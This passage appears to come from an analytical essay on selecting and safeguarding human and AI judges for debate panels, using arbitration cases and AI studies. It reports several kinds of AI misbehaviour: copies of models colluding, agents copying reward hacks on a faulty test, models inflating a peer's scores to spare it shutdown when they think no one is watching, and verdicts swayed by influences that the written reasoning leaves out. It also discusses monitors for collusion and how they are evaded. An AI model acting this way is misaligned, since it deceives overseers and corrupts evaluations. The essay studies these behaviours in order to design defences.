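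Some apparent remedies make this worse. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators try harder to please firms when a seat is worth more. Giving each side more strikes also hurts uninformed investors. Using roughly 9,000 claims, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found in an earlier draft with the same title that firms' advantage fell by more than half after a 2007 rule reduced the number of strikes. Fewer strikes also reduce the informed side's advantage in the five-candidate example. If each side has one strike and an official draws the chair from the three names left, an informed A that strikes first gets an average lean of +0.5 instead of +1.

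These results measure who benefits but not who is right, so a low award may be correct. The $60,000 is also a model's estimate, not the outcome of a trial. Still, Egan and colleagues give good reason to doubt that equal rights to strike are enough when one side knows more than the other.

The same imbalance could easily arise in AI debate. A large developer can test every candidate chair on thousands of old debates, while a small auditing firm may have no such archive and only a small computing budget. Whoever runs the panel could test all the candidates and give both sides the same results. Companies that sell judge models would still have an incentive to please the side with the better private tests, so a model's maker should not know which disputes the model will judge or who will strike names.

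### Judges who balance their records

Klement and Neeman show that giving both sides a record of each candidate's past verdicts can make arbitrators less accurate. In their model, an arbitrator can decide at most two cases. Some arbitrators always favour plaintiffs or always favour defendants. The rest know the right answer and prefer to give it, but they also want the fee for a second case. The parties receive three names and each may strike one.

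Suppose the parties think there is a 40 percent chance that an arbitrator always rules for developers, and that she otherwise decides correctly. Suppose they also think developers are right half the time. If she rules for a developer, their estimate of the chance that she is biased rises to 57 percent. If she rules against one, it falls to zero, because a biased arbitrator would never have done so. So when the developer is right, she can show that she is unbiased only by giving the wrong verdict.

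In the model, the arbitrators under the most suspicion are the most likely to do this, and higher fees tempt more of them, so an even record of wins and losses is poor evidence of neutrality. When candidates lean in both directions, letting the parties strike names without seeing past verdicts leads to more accurate decisions than a random draw. Showing them past verdicts improves accuracy further if fees are low, because they can remove biased arbitrators more easily, but it can do more harm than good if fees are high.

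Striking can be worse than a random draw when every candidate leans the same way or not at all. If the candidates' leanings are 0, +2 and +2, A strikes the neutral candidate and B can strike only one of the others, so the chair leans +2. A random draw would give an average lean of +1.33.

If buyers treated an even record as a sign of quality, a company could also train an AI judge to produce one. That judge might rule against a developer merely because it had ruled for several others. Wiping its memory between cases would not prevent this if training had already taught it to favour whichever side usually loses.

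### Blind appointment and jointly chosen panels

An organiser who worries about partisan appointees can use blind appointment instead of relying on the chair to break the tie. The rules of the International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution, an American arbitration body, let the parties choose two arbitrators who serve "without knowing which party designated each of them", according to the law firm Aceris Law. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) argues that blinding reduces bias while keeping the benefits of letting parties take part, though it has practical limits.

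Blinding can remove only the affiliation effect, not the selection effect, and a judge may still guess who chose them. Florence Jaeger, a reader commenting on the Wolters Kluwer post about Puig and Strezhnev's experiment, suggested that appointees would work out who had chosen them once the tribunal began discussing the facts. An arbitrator known for favouring investors could easily guess whether the investor or the government named him.

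An AI judge might also guess which side appointed it by recognising its own model family's style in that side's arguments, although no published test appears to show whether judges would do this. An organiser could have a separate model rewrite both sides' arguments in a uniform style, but this might lose details. The organiser could also choose some judges at random, so that a familiar style would be weaker evidence of which side had appointed the judge.

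A jointly chosen panel deals with selection more directly, since neither side names a judge alone. Suppose nine candidates lean towards A by −2 to +2, in steps of 0.5. Each side strikes the three least favourable to it, leaving judges who lean −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Under party appointment, A would name the candidate at +2 and B the candidate at −2. If the chair is neutral in both cases and the judges' errors are independent, the jointly chosen panel is accurate 76.8 percent of the time under the voting model, compared with 73.0 percent for the party-appointed panel.

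The joint method makes the panel less varied, because each side strikes the candidates most sympathetic to the other, and these may be the only ones who understand an unusual argument. It also makes unequal knowledge of the candidates' leanings more dangerous. If only A knows the leanings and strikes first, all three seats lean +0.75 on average, and B has no appointee of its own to object.

### Models as candidates

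The choice of AI model can change who wins a dispute, even when the models receive identical instructions. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by three people from the dispute resolution platform Kleros, reports a test on 99 real disputes. Customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, had complained about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Randomly selected jurors from the Kleros community had already decided the cases.

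ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' total. Both models ruled for the company in the great majority of cases, so their leanings differed only in degree, although the post describes different models as capable of opposite leanings.

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer version, reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changed verdicts moved from the customer to the company, leaving customers with only five wins. Random changes would rarely be so lopsided. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

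A chair that seems to lean towards companies may therefore be applying a stricter burden of proof. In a debate over whether an AI system is safe to release, a chair that requires the auditor to prove danger will favour the developer, while one that requires the developer to prove safety will favour the auditor. The organiser should state in the debate question which side has the burden of proof, because otherwise the sides will fight over it when choosing the model.

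The sides also have to specify which version of a model will chair. If the provider replaces the model between the appointment and the debate, the sides may get a chair that neither would have accepted. Wolters Kluwer's contributors suggest disclosing the version, keeping lists of approved models, letting parties challenge a choice, and using panels of several models to average out their leanings. Averaging works only if the leanings differ in direction, and all three models in the test ruled for the company at least 86 percent of the time. Those rulings may have been right, but there was no independent record of who deserved to win, and agreement with the jurors does not prove that the models were accurate.

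### Testing a chair on known answers

Klement and Neeman think that a record of whether arbitrators' past decisions were correct would be purely beneficial, unlike a record of who won. Such records hardly ever exist in arbitration, because an award is usually final and nobody checks whether it was correct. An organiser of AI debates can create one by having candidate judges decide debates on questions with known answers.

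Such a test measures accuracy and bias separately. Suppose a candidate is correct 85 percent of the time when the developer is right and 65 percent when the auditor is right. Its average accuracy is 75 percent, and the 20-point gap corresponds to a partisanship of 0.2 towards developers. If each side were right on half the questions, developers would win 60 percent of the candidate's verdicts. A perfect judge would also give developers 60 percent of its verdicts if they were right that often, so the organiser could not distinguish the two judges by their verdict counts alone. With 200 questions of each kind, the organiser could estimate the gap to within about 8 points.

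Two candidates should judge the same debates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares models this way, on the questions where one is right and the other is wrong. If one candidate is right on 30 of those questions and the other on 15, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

Testing also protects against a weakness of strikes. Suppose five unbiased candidates are right 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the time, and each side knows whether its own answer is right. The side with the right answer strikes the two least accurate candidates, and the side with the wrong answer strikes the two most accurate. This leaves a chair who is right only 70 percent of the time. Strikes remove the most accurate candidates for the same reason they remove the most biased ones, so an organiser should set a high standard of accuracy before letting either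 side strike anyone.

As with tests for shared errors, the test questions have to resemble the dispute. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared AI judges' ratings of summaries with reference ratings on several datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek R1's ratings of whether summaries were complete scored 0.68 on one dataset, among the best results, and 0.05 on another. GPT-OSS-20B ranged from −0.10 to 0.62. An organiser who had tested either model on only one dataset could have badly misjudged it.

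Some real disputes have a recorded outcome. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. When bettors disagree about what happened, a system called UMA settles the question. Models with web access matched 89.58 percent of its final decisions. These disputes are useful test cases, although UMA can make mistakes and a model searching the web might find reports of the decision itself. For safety disputes, an organiser could build AI systems with planted faults, so that it knows which are unsafe.

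If no answers are available, an organiser could choose the candidate that agrees most with the others. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, chose DeepSeek-v3.2 as its main judge partly because that model agreed with the majority of four other judges on 84 percent of items. The least typical judge did so on 68 percent. This method screens out eccentric judges, but it may also favour a candidate that makes common mistakes, because AI judges share many errors.

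In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges rated models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their ratings were consistent with one another but correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The quality of a model's reasoning also gave almost no indication of whether it had correctly predicted the court's decision. A candidate's verdicts therefore need to be tested even if its opinions are well written.

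As in Kohli's tests, the best single judge may be as good as a panel. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI judges assessed chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with human experts' consensus was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74.

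Makers could rig the test by training their candidates on its questions, so the organiser has to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The hardest problem is that a chair could pass every available test and still fail on questions that nobody can yet settle.

For a debate between organisations, the organiser could reject candidates with low accuracy or a large gap, share the results with both sides, and let each side strike the same number of the remaining candidates. In a training run, drawing a chair at random from the qualified candidates would be safer, because debaters allowed to strike candidates could learn to remove the judges who catch their mistakes.

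## Collusion and leaks between judges and parties

A chair who starts a case neutral may not stay neutral, and two appointed judges who seem to oppose each other may have made a deal. The voting model leaves out both possibilities because its judges never communicate with one another or with the sides. On a real panel, information and favours can pass through four channels.

| Channel | What they exchange | Who gains | Effect on verdicts |
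|---|---|---|---|
| An appointed judge and the side that named it | News of the deliberations, arguments, instructions or pressure | That side | Partisan |
| The two appointed judges | Votes in different disputes, or on different issues in one dispute | Each side in turn | Uninformative |
| An appointed judge and the chair | The chair's support, in return for work, goodwill or future appointments | The side that named the judge | Partisan |
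| Both debaters and the whole panel | Shared habits, signals or interests | Whoever benefits from a fixed answer | Uninformative |

A partisan verdict favours one side regardless of the merits, while an uninformative verdict may favour neither side in the long run but doesn't help identify the right answer.

A deal between the two appointed judges can do more harm than open partisanship, which at least leaves the decision to the chair. Suppose the appointees sit together in two disputes, agree that side A will win the first and side B the second, and outvote the chair both times. If they ignore the merits, each verdict is right only half the time, but the panel's record looks fair because each side has won once. Debaters trained on such verdicts would learn nothing about which answers were right.

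If one side's appointed judge wins over the chair, that side wins every dispute. When each side is right equally often, those verdicts are also right half the time, but the lopsided record might reveal the arrangement.

Only one debater can win the verdict, but both could still share an interest in the result. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether that model is safe, and the judges belong to the same model family. If the debaters and judges all leaned towards keeping the model in use, the panel would approve it whether or not it was safe, and the developer would benefit without having asked for help.

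### Leaks and pressure in human tribunals

The best-documented leak occurred in the arbitration of a border dispute between Croatia and Slovenia. The two countries jointly chose three of the tribunal's five members and appointed one each. After the hearing ended in June 2014, Slovenia's appointee, Jernej Sekolec, talked about the confidential deliberations by telephone with Simona Drenik, an official representing Slovenia. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016), he told her which issues he expected Slovenia to win or lose and discussed how to improve its chances. He also asked her for documents that he could present to his colleagues as his own. In *Excerpts from Recordings of Conversations* (2015), a transcript on the Croatian foreign ministry's website, he tells her that the tribunal's president had repeatedly mentioned splitting a disputed bay two thirds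 to one third.

Croatia became suspicious after Slovenia's foreign minister talked about the case on television. In May 2015 the tribunal reminded both countries that arbitrators and parties must not communicate privately. Proof came in July, when Serbian and Croatian newspapers published recordings of two calls, which they had obtained from an unknown source. Sekolec and Drenik resigned within days. Croatia's appointee resigned soon after, and Croatia declared it would no longer apply the arbitration agreement.

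The tribunal continued, and its president filled the two empty seats with a Norwegian and a Swiss arbitrator. The tribunal had the calls translated, showed both countries the two documents Sekolec had submitted, and found no facts or arguments in them that were not already in the case file. It disregarded the notes of both departed arbitrators and offered to consider reopening the hearing. In June 2016 it ruled that these steps had restored the balance between the parties and that Croatia therefore had no right to end the arbitration. Croatia has refused to accept the final award, issued in 2017.

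The tribunal's reasoning is convincing about the documents but less convincing about whether Sekolec had influenced its members. Three of the five had deliberated with him while he was taking advice from Slovenia. They could not forget what he had said, so the tribunal had to rely on their own judgement that it had not affected them. An AI panel has a better remedy, because the organiser can discard the whole deliberation and start again with copies of the judges that never saw it.

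In *Victor Pey Casado v. Chile*, an investment case that the Permanent Court of Arbitration award also discusses, an arbitrator gave part of a draft decision to the party that had appointed him. He resigned, and the tribunal sent the draft to the other party and held a new hearing on specified questions. Both tribunals could repair the damage because somebody discovered each leak before the final award, but nobody knows how many leaks go undiscovered.

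In the Alaska boundary case, Rogers describes "personal and confidential" letters in which President Theodore Roosevelt told the American appointees what result he wanted. One appointee, Elihu Root, reportedly sent Washington a British arbitrator's private views, which he had learned on social visits to the man's country estate. The tribunal was evenly divided, so the United States needed a British appointee's vote to win, and Root's report could help it work out whose vote it might get.

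Pressure can start before an arbitrator has accepted the post. In *Loewen*, Canadian investors argued that a Mississippi court's $500 million judgment had denied them the justice that NAFTA guaranteed. Justice Department officials warned the American appointee about NAFTA at a meeting before he accepted, so a ban on private contact during the case would not have covered it. He later disclosed the meeting, but his account does not prove that the pressure changed his vote.

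The French businessman Bernard Tapie won an arbitration over the sale of shares in Adidas, but the Paris Court of Appeal annulled the award in 2015. The court found that the arbitrator Tapie appointed had concealed long-standing ties with him and had taken control of the tribunal. He prepared the tribunal's terms of reference, drafted its questions to the parties and wrote most of the award. According to the judgment, as Rogers quotes it, the other two arbitrators deferred to him out of "convenience, blind trust, prejudice, or even incompetence". They needed no reward beyond relief from the work. An AI chair that lets one appointee write the first draft of a verdict could cede control in the same way, particularly if the draft is long and well argued.

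### Loyalty to the tribunal

Arbitrators can also protect one another without agreeing to. Dunoff, Giorgetti and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of Independence and Impartiality of Arbitrators*, report that a fairly small group receives a dominant share of appointments in investment arbitration. Some of them also work as lawyers or experts in other cases. Someone who chairs one case may be an appointee in a later one, or may appear as a lawyer before a colleague who is chairing.

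Suppose an arbitrator believes the other two are about to make a mistake. Objecting has a 30 percent chance of correcting it and a 20 percent chance of losing the arbitrator a later appointment as chair. If the arbitrator values that appointment more than one and a half times as much as correcting the mistake, the arbitrator does better to keep quiet. When all three reason this way, the first view voiced is likely to prevail. The verdict need not favour either party, but the second and third opinions add little to it. Dissents may bring work from the parties, as Peinhardt and Miller's figures suggest, but they do not help an arbitrator who depends on colleagues for appointments.

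Conflict-of-interest rules are poorly suited to this problem because they mainly concern ties between an arbitrator and a party. Even those ties are hard to challenge. Dunoff and colleagues cite a study of 13 challenges over repeat appointments in ICSID cases, only one of which succeeded. They worry more about the effect on the whole system and on outsiders than on the parties to a single dispute.

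A developer could accidentally recreate this dependence among AI judges by rewarding them in training for agreeing with the panel's majority. Each judge would then do best by predicting the other judges' votes. The judges would learn to agree more often, and a reader might mistake this agreement for greater accuracy.

### Copies that coordinate without communicating

A human appointee has to contact the appointing party to learn what it wants, but a judge and a debater that are copies of the same model may not need to communicate, because copies tend to make the same choices.

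In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city. When the task rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72 percent of the time and two people matched 31 percent of the time. When it rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Pairing different models reduced agreement. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy made little difference, so hiding the other player's identity would probably not prevent this kind of coordination.

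*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 20 models often coordinated at least as well as people, and that models from the same family coordinated best. The models did worse when the obvious choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge, and more reasoning did not help.

These tasks openly rewarded coordination. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) studied copies that were told not to share answers and did not know that other copies were taking part. Many shared answers anyway. Larger groups did so more often, and the average rate among pairs was less than a third of the rate in groups of 128. The rate for pairs is more relevant here, since a debater and its judge are only a pair. The rule against sharing reduced it in eight of the 14 models tested but did not reliably prevent it. Groups that mixed models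 colluded less than expected from each model's rate on its own.

None of these experiments involved judging a debate, but they are a good reason not to count a debater and an appointed judge from the same model as separate checks. The judge may accept an argument for the same mistaken reason that led the debater to make it. It may also recognise cues that the debater naturally uses and that a judge from another model family would miss.

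Knowing how similar they are can change how models behave when their interests conflict. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score for how similar the other player was to them. Six moved from never cooperating at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all at 100 percent. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain, which cooperating would increase if the other player was likely to make the same choice.

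Two appointed judges who reasoned like this might find it easier to trade votes, which is a reason to hide their model families from each other. But the same reasoning could help when the sides choose their judges. If the debaters are copies of the same model, and each values an accurate verdict and expects the other to choose as it does, both might name impartial judges and escape the prisoner's dilemma that Fernandez-Armesto described.

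### How cheating spreads, and how models shield one another

Judges may also learn from one another that breaking a rule is acceptable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents and six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not solve it as written.

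Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated.

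In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled the work, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Behaviour also differed greatly between models. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

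Vaid did not test judging panels. The agents may have copied cheats partly because the code showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, whereas any judge already knows how to vote for its side. The effect of permission could still carry over to a panel. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. Judges that could read past cases decided by partisan votes might likewise conclude that partisanship was allowed.

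The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest teammate warned them, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, compared with 82 percent if it had already been recorded as accepted. A judge who suspects a colleague of partisanship should therefore be able to report it before the panel announces its verdict.

Other research suggests that AI evaluators may protect the models they judge. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models acting as evaluators raised a weak model's scores when a poor result would have led to its shutdown. The scenarios were artificial. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models' self-protection in earlier reports depended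 largely on prompts that stressed the importance of a goal, but Dawn Song, who led the new research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

A debate about shutting down a model could have three AI judges all biased the same way, even though rival sides appointed two of them. Party appointment corrects a bias only if at least one side can find a judge without it, so an auditor arguing for a shutdown would have a good reason to appoint a human judge.

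### What each safeguard would stop

A ban on private contact is meant to stop a judge from conferring secretly with the side that chose it. The Croatian and Slovenian tribunal had such a ban, and Sekolec broke it. With AI judges, the organiser can enforce the ban by running the judges where neither side can reach them, writing their instructions itself, and releasing nothing about the deliberations before the verdict. If the sides are to see a draft, both should receive it at the same time.

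The ban on contact prevents a side from briefing its judge or checking that a candidate is suitable. Dunoff and colleagues note that some legal systems treat a meeting before appointment as ordinary diligence, while others consider it unethical. An organiser could allow one recorded meeting and give the opponent the transcript. Under either rule, copies of the same model could still coordinate without contact, so the organiser should also bar a side from appointing a judge from its own debater's model family. This narrows the side's choice but also removes one source of same-family preference.

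Recording votes before discussion makes it harder for an appointee to dominate the chair, as Tapie's appointee did. Each judge has to reach a view before reading anyone else's draft, and the organiser can see who later changed their vote and in whose favour. A pattern of switches in opposite directions across several disputes might expose vote trading, but judges who made a deal before the first vote would leave no such trace. The votes should stay sealed during the discussion so that they do not sway the other judges. The main drawback is that people may defend a position more stubbornly once they have recorded it.

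Reading the judges' discussion is a poor substitute for recording their votes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could spot collusion in a committee, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of colluding from honest committees. The monitors scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. Even the later score is weak evidence about debate panels. The vote revealed the collusion because members of honest committees rarely voted for the colluders' target, whereas honest judges on a debate panel often vote for either side.

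Written reasons discourage deals between judges to some extent, since a judge who trades a vote has to justify the result. They work best if every judge writes separately. In the Tapie case, one member wrote most of the award, so its reasons revealed little about what the others thought. Written reasons are less useful against hidden influences. In *Context Over Content*, the consequences of its verdicts made one judge model more lenient, but its reasoning did not mention them in any of 4,560 judgments. Reasons also take time to read and, like draft verdicts, could teach debaters during training what persuades the judges.

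Rotation weakens deals that depend on future cases. Two appointees cannot easily trade votes across cases if they are unlikely to sit together again, and a chair drawn at random does not owe the post to either of them. The drawback is that a side cannot keep a judge it trusts, and human panels lose the experience of working together. Replacing one copy of a model with another does not count as rotation, because the copies share the same tendencies. Even so, each case should start with a fresh copy. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

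Audits against known answers can reveal damage from all four channels, including a bias that both debaters and the whole panel share, because they don't rely on anyone's account of how the panel reached its verdicts. The organiser has to test the complete panel rather than the chair alone, with the judges the sides chose and the usual deliberation. To look for coordination between a debater and its judge, the organiser could repeat some debates with an equally accurate judge from another family. The organiser has reason to exclude the original judge if it supports the debater much more often than the substitute does.

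Occasional collusion is hard to detect. If it makes one verdict in ten random, the accuracy of the voting model's impartial panel falls from 78.4 to 75.6 percent. An audit would need about 900 debates to distinguish that fall from chance with reasonable confidence. The audit also works only if the panel can't tell it from a real dispute. Kahn reports that some models graded another model accurately when they thought people were watching, but changed its scores when they thought nobody was.
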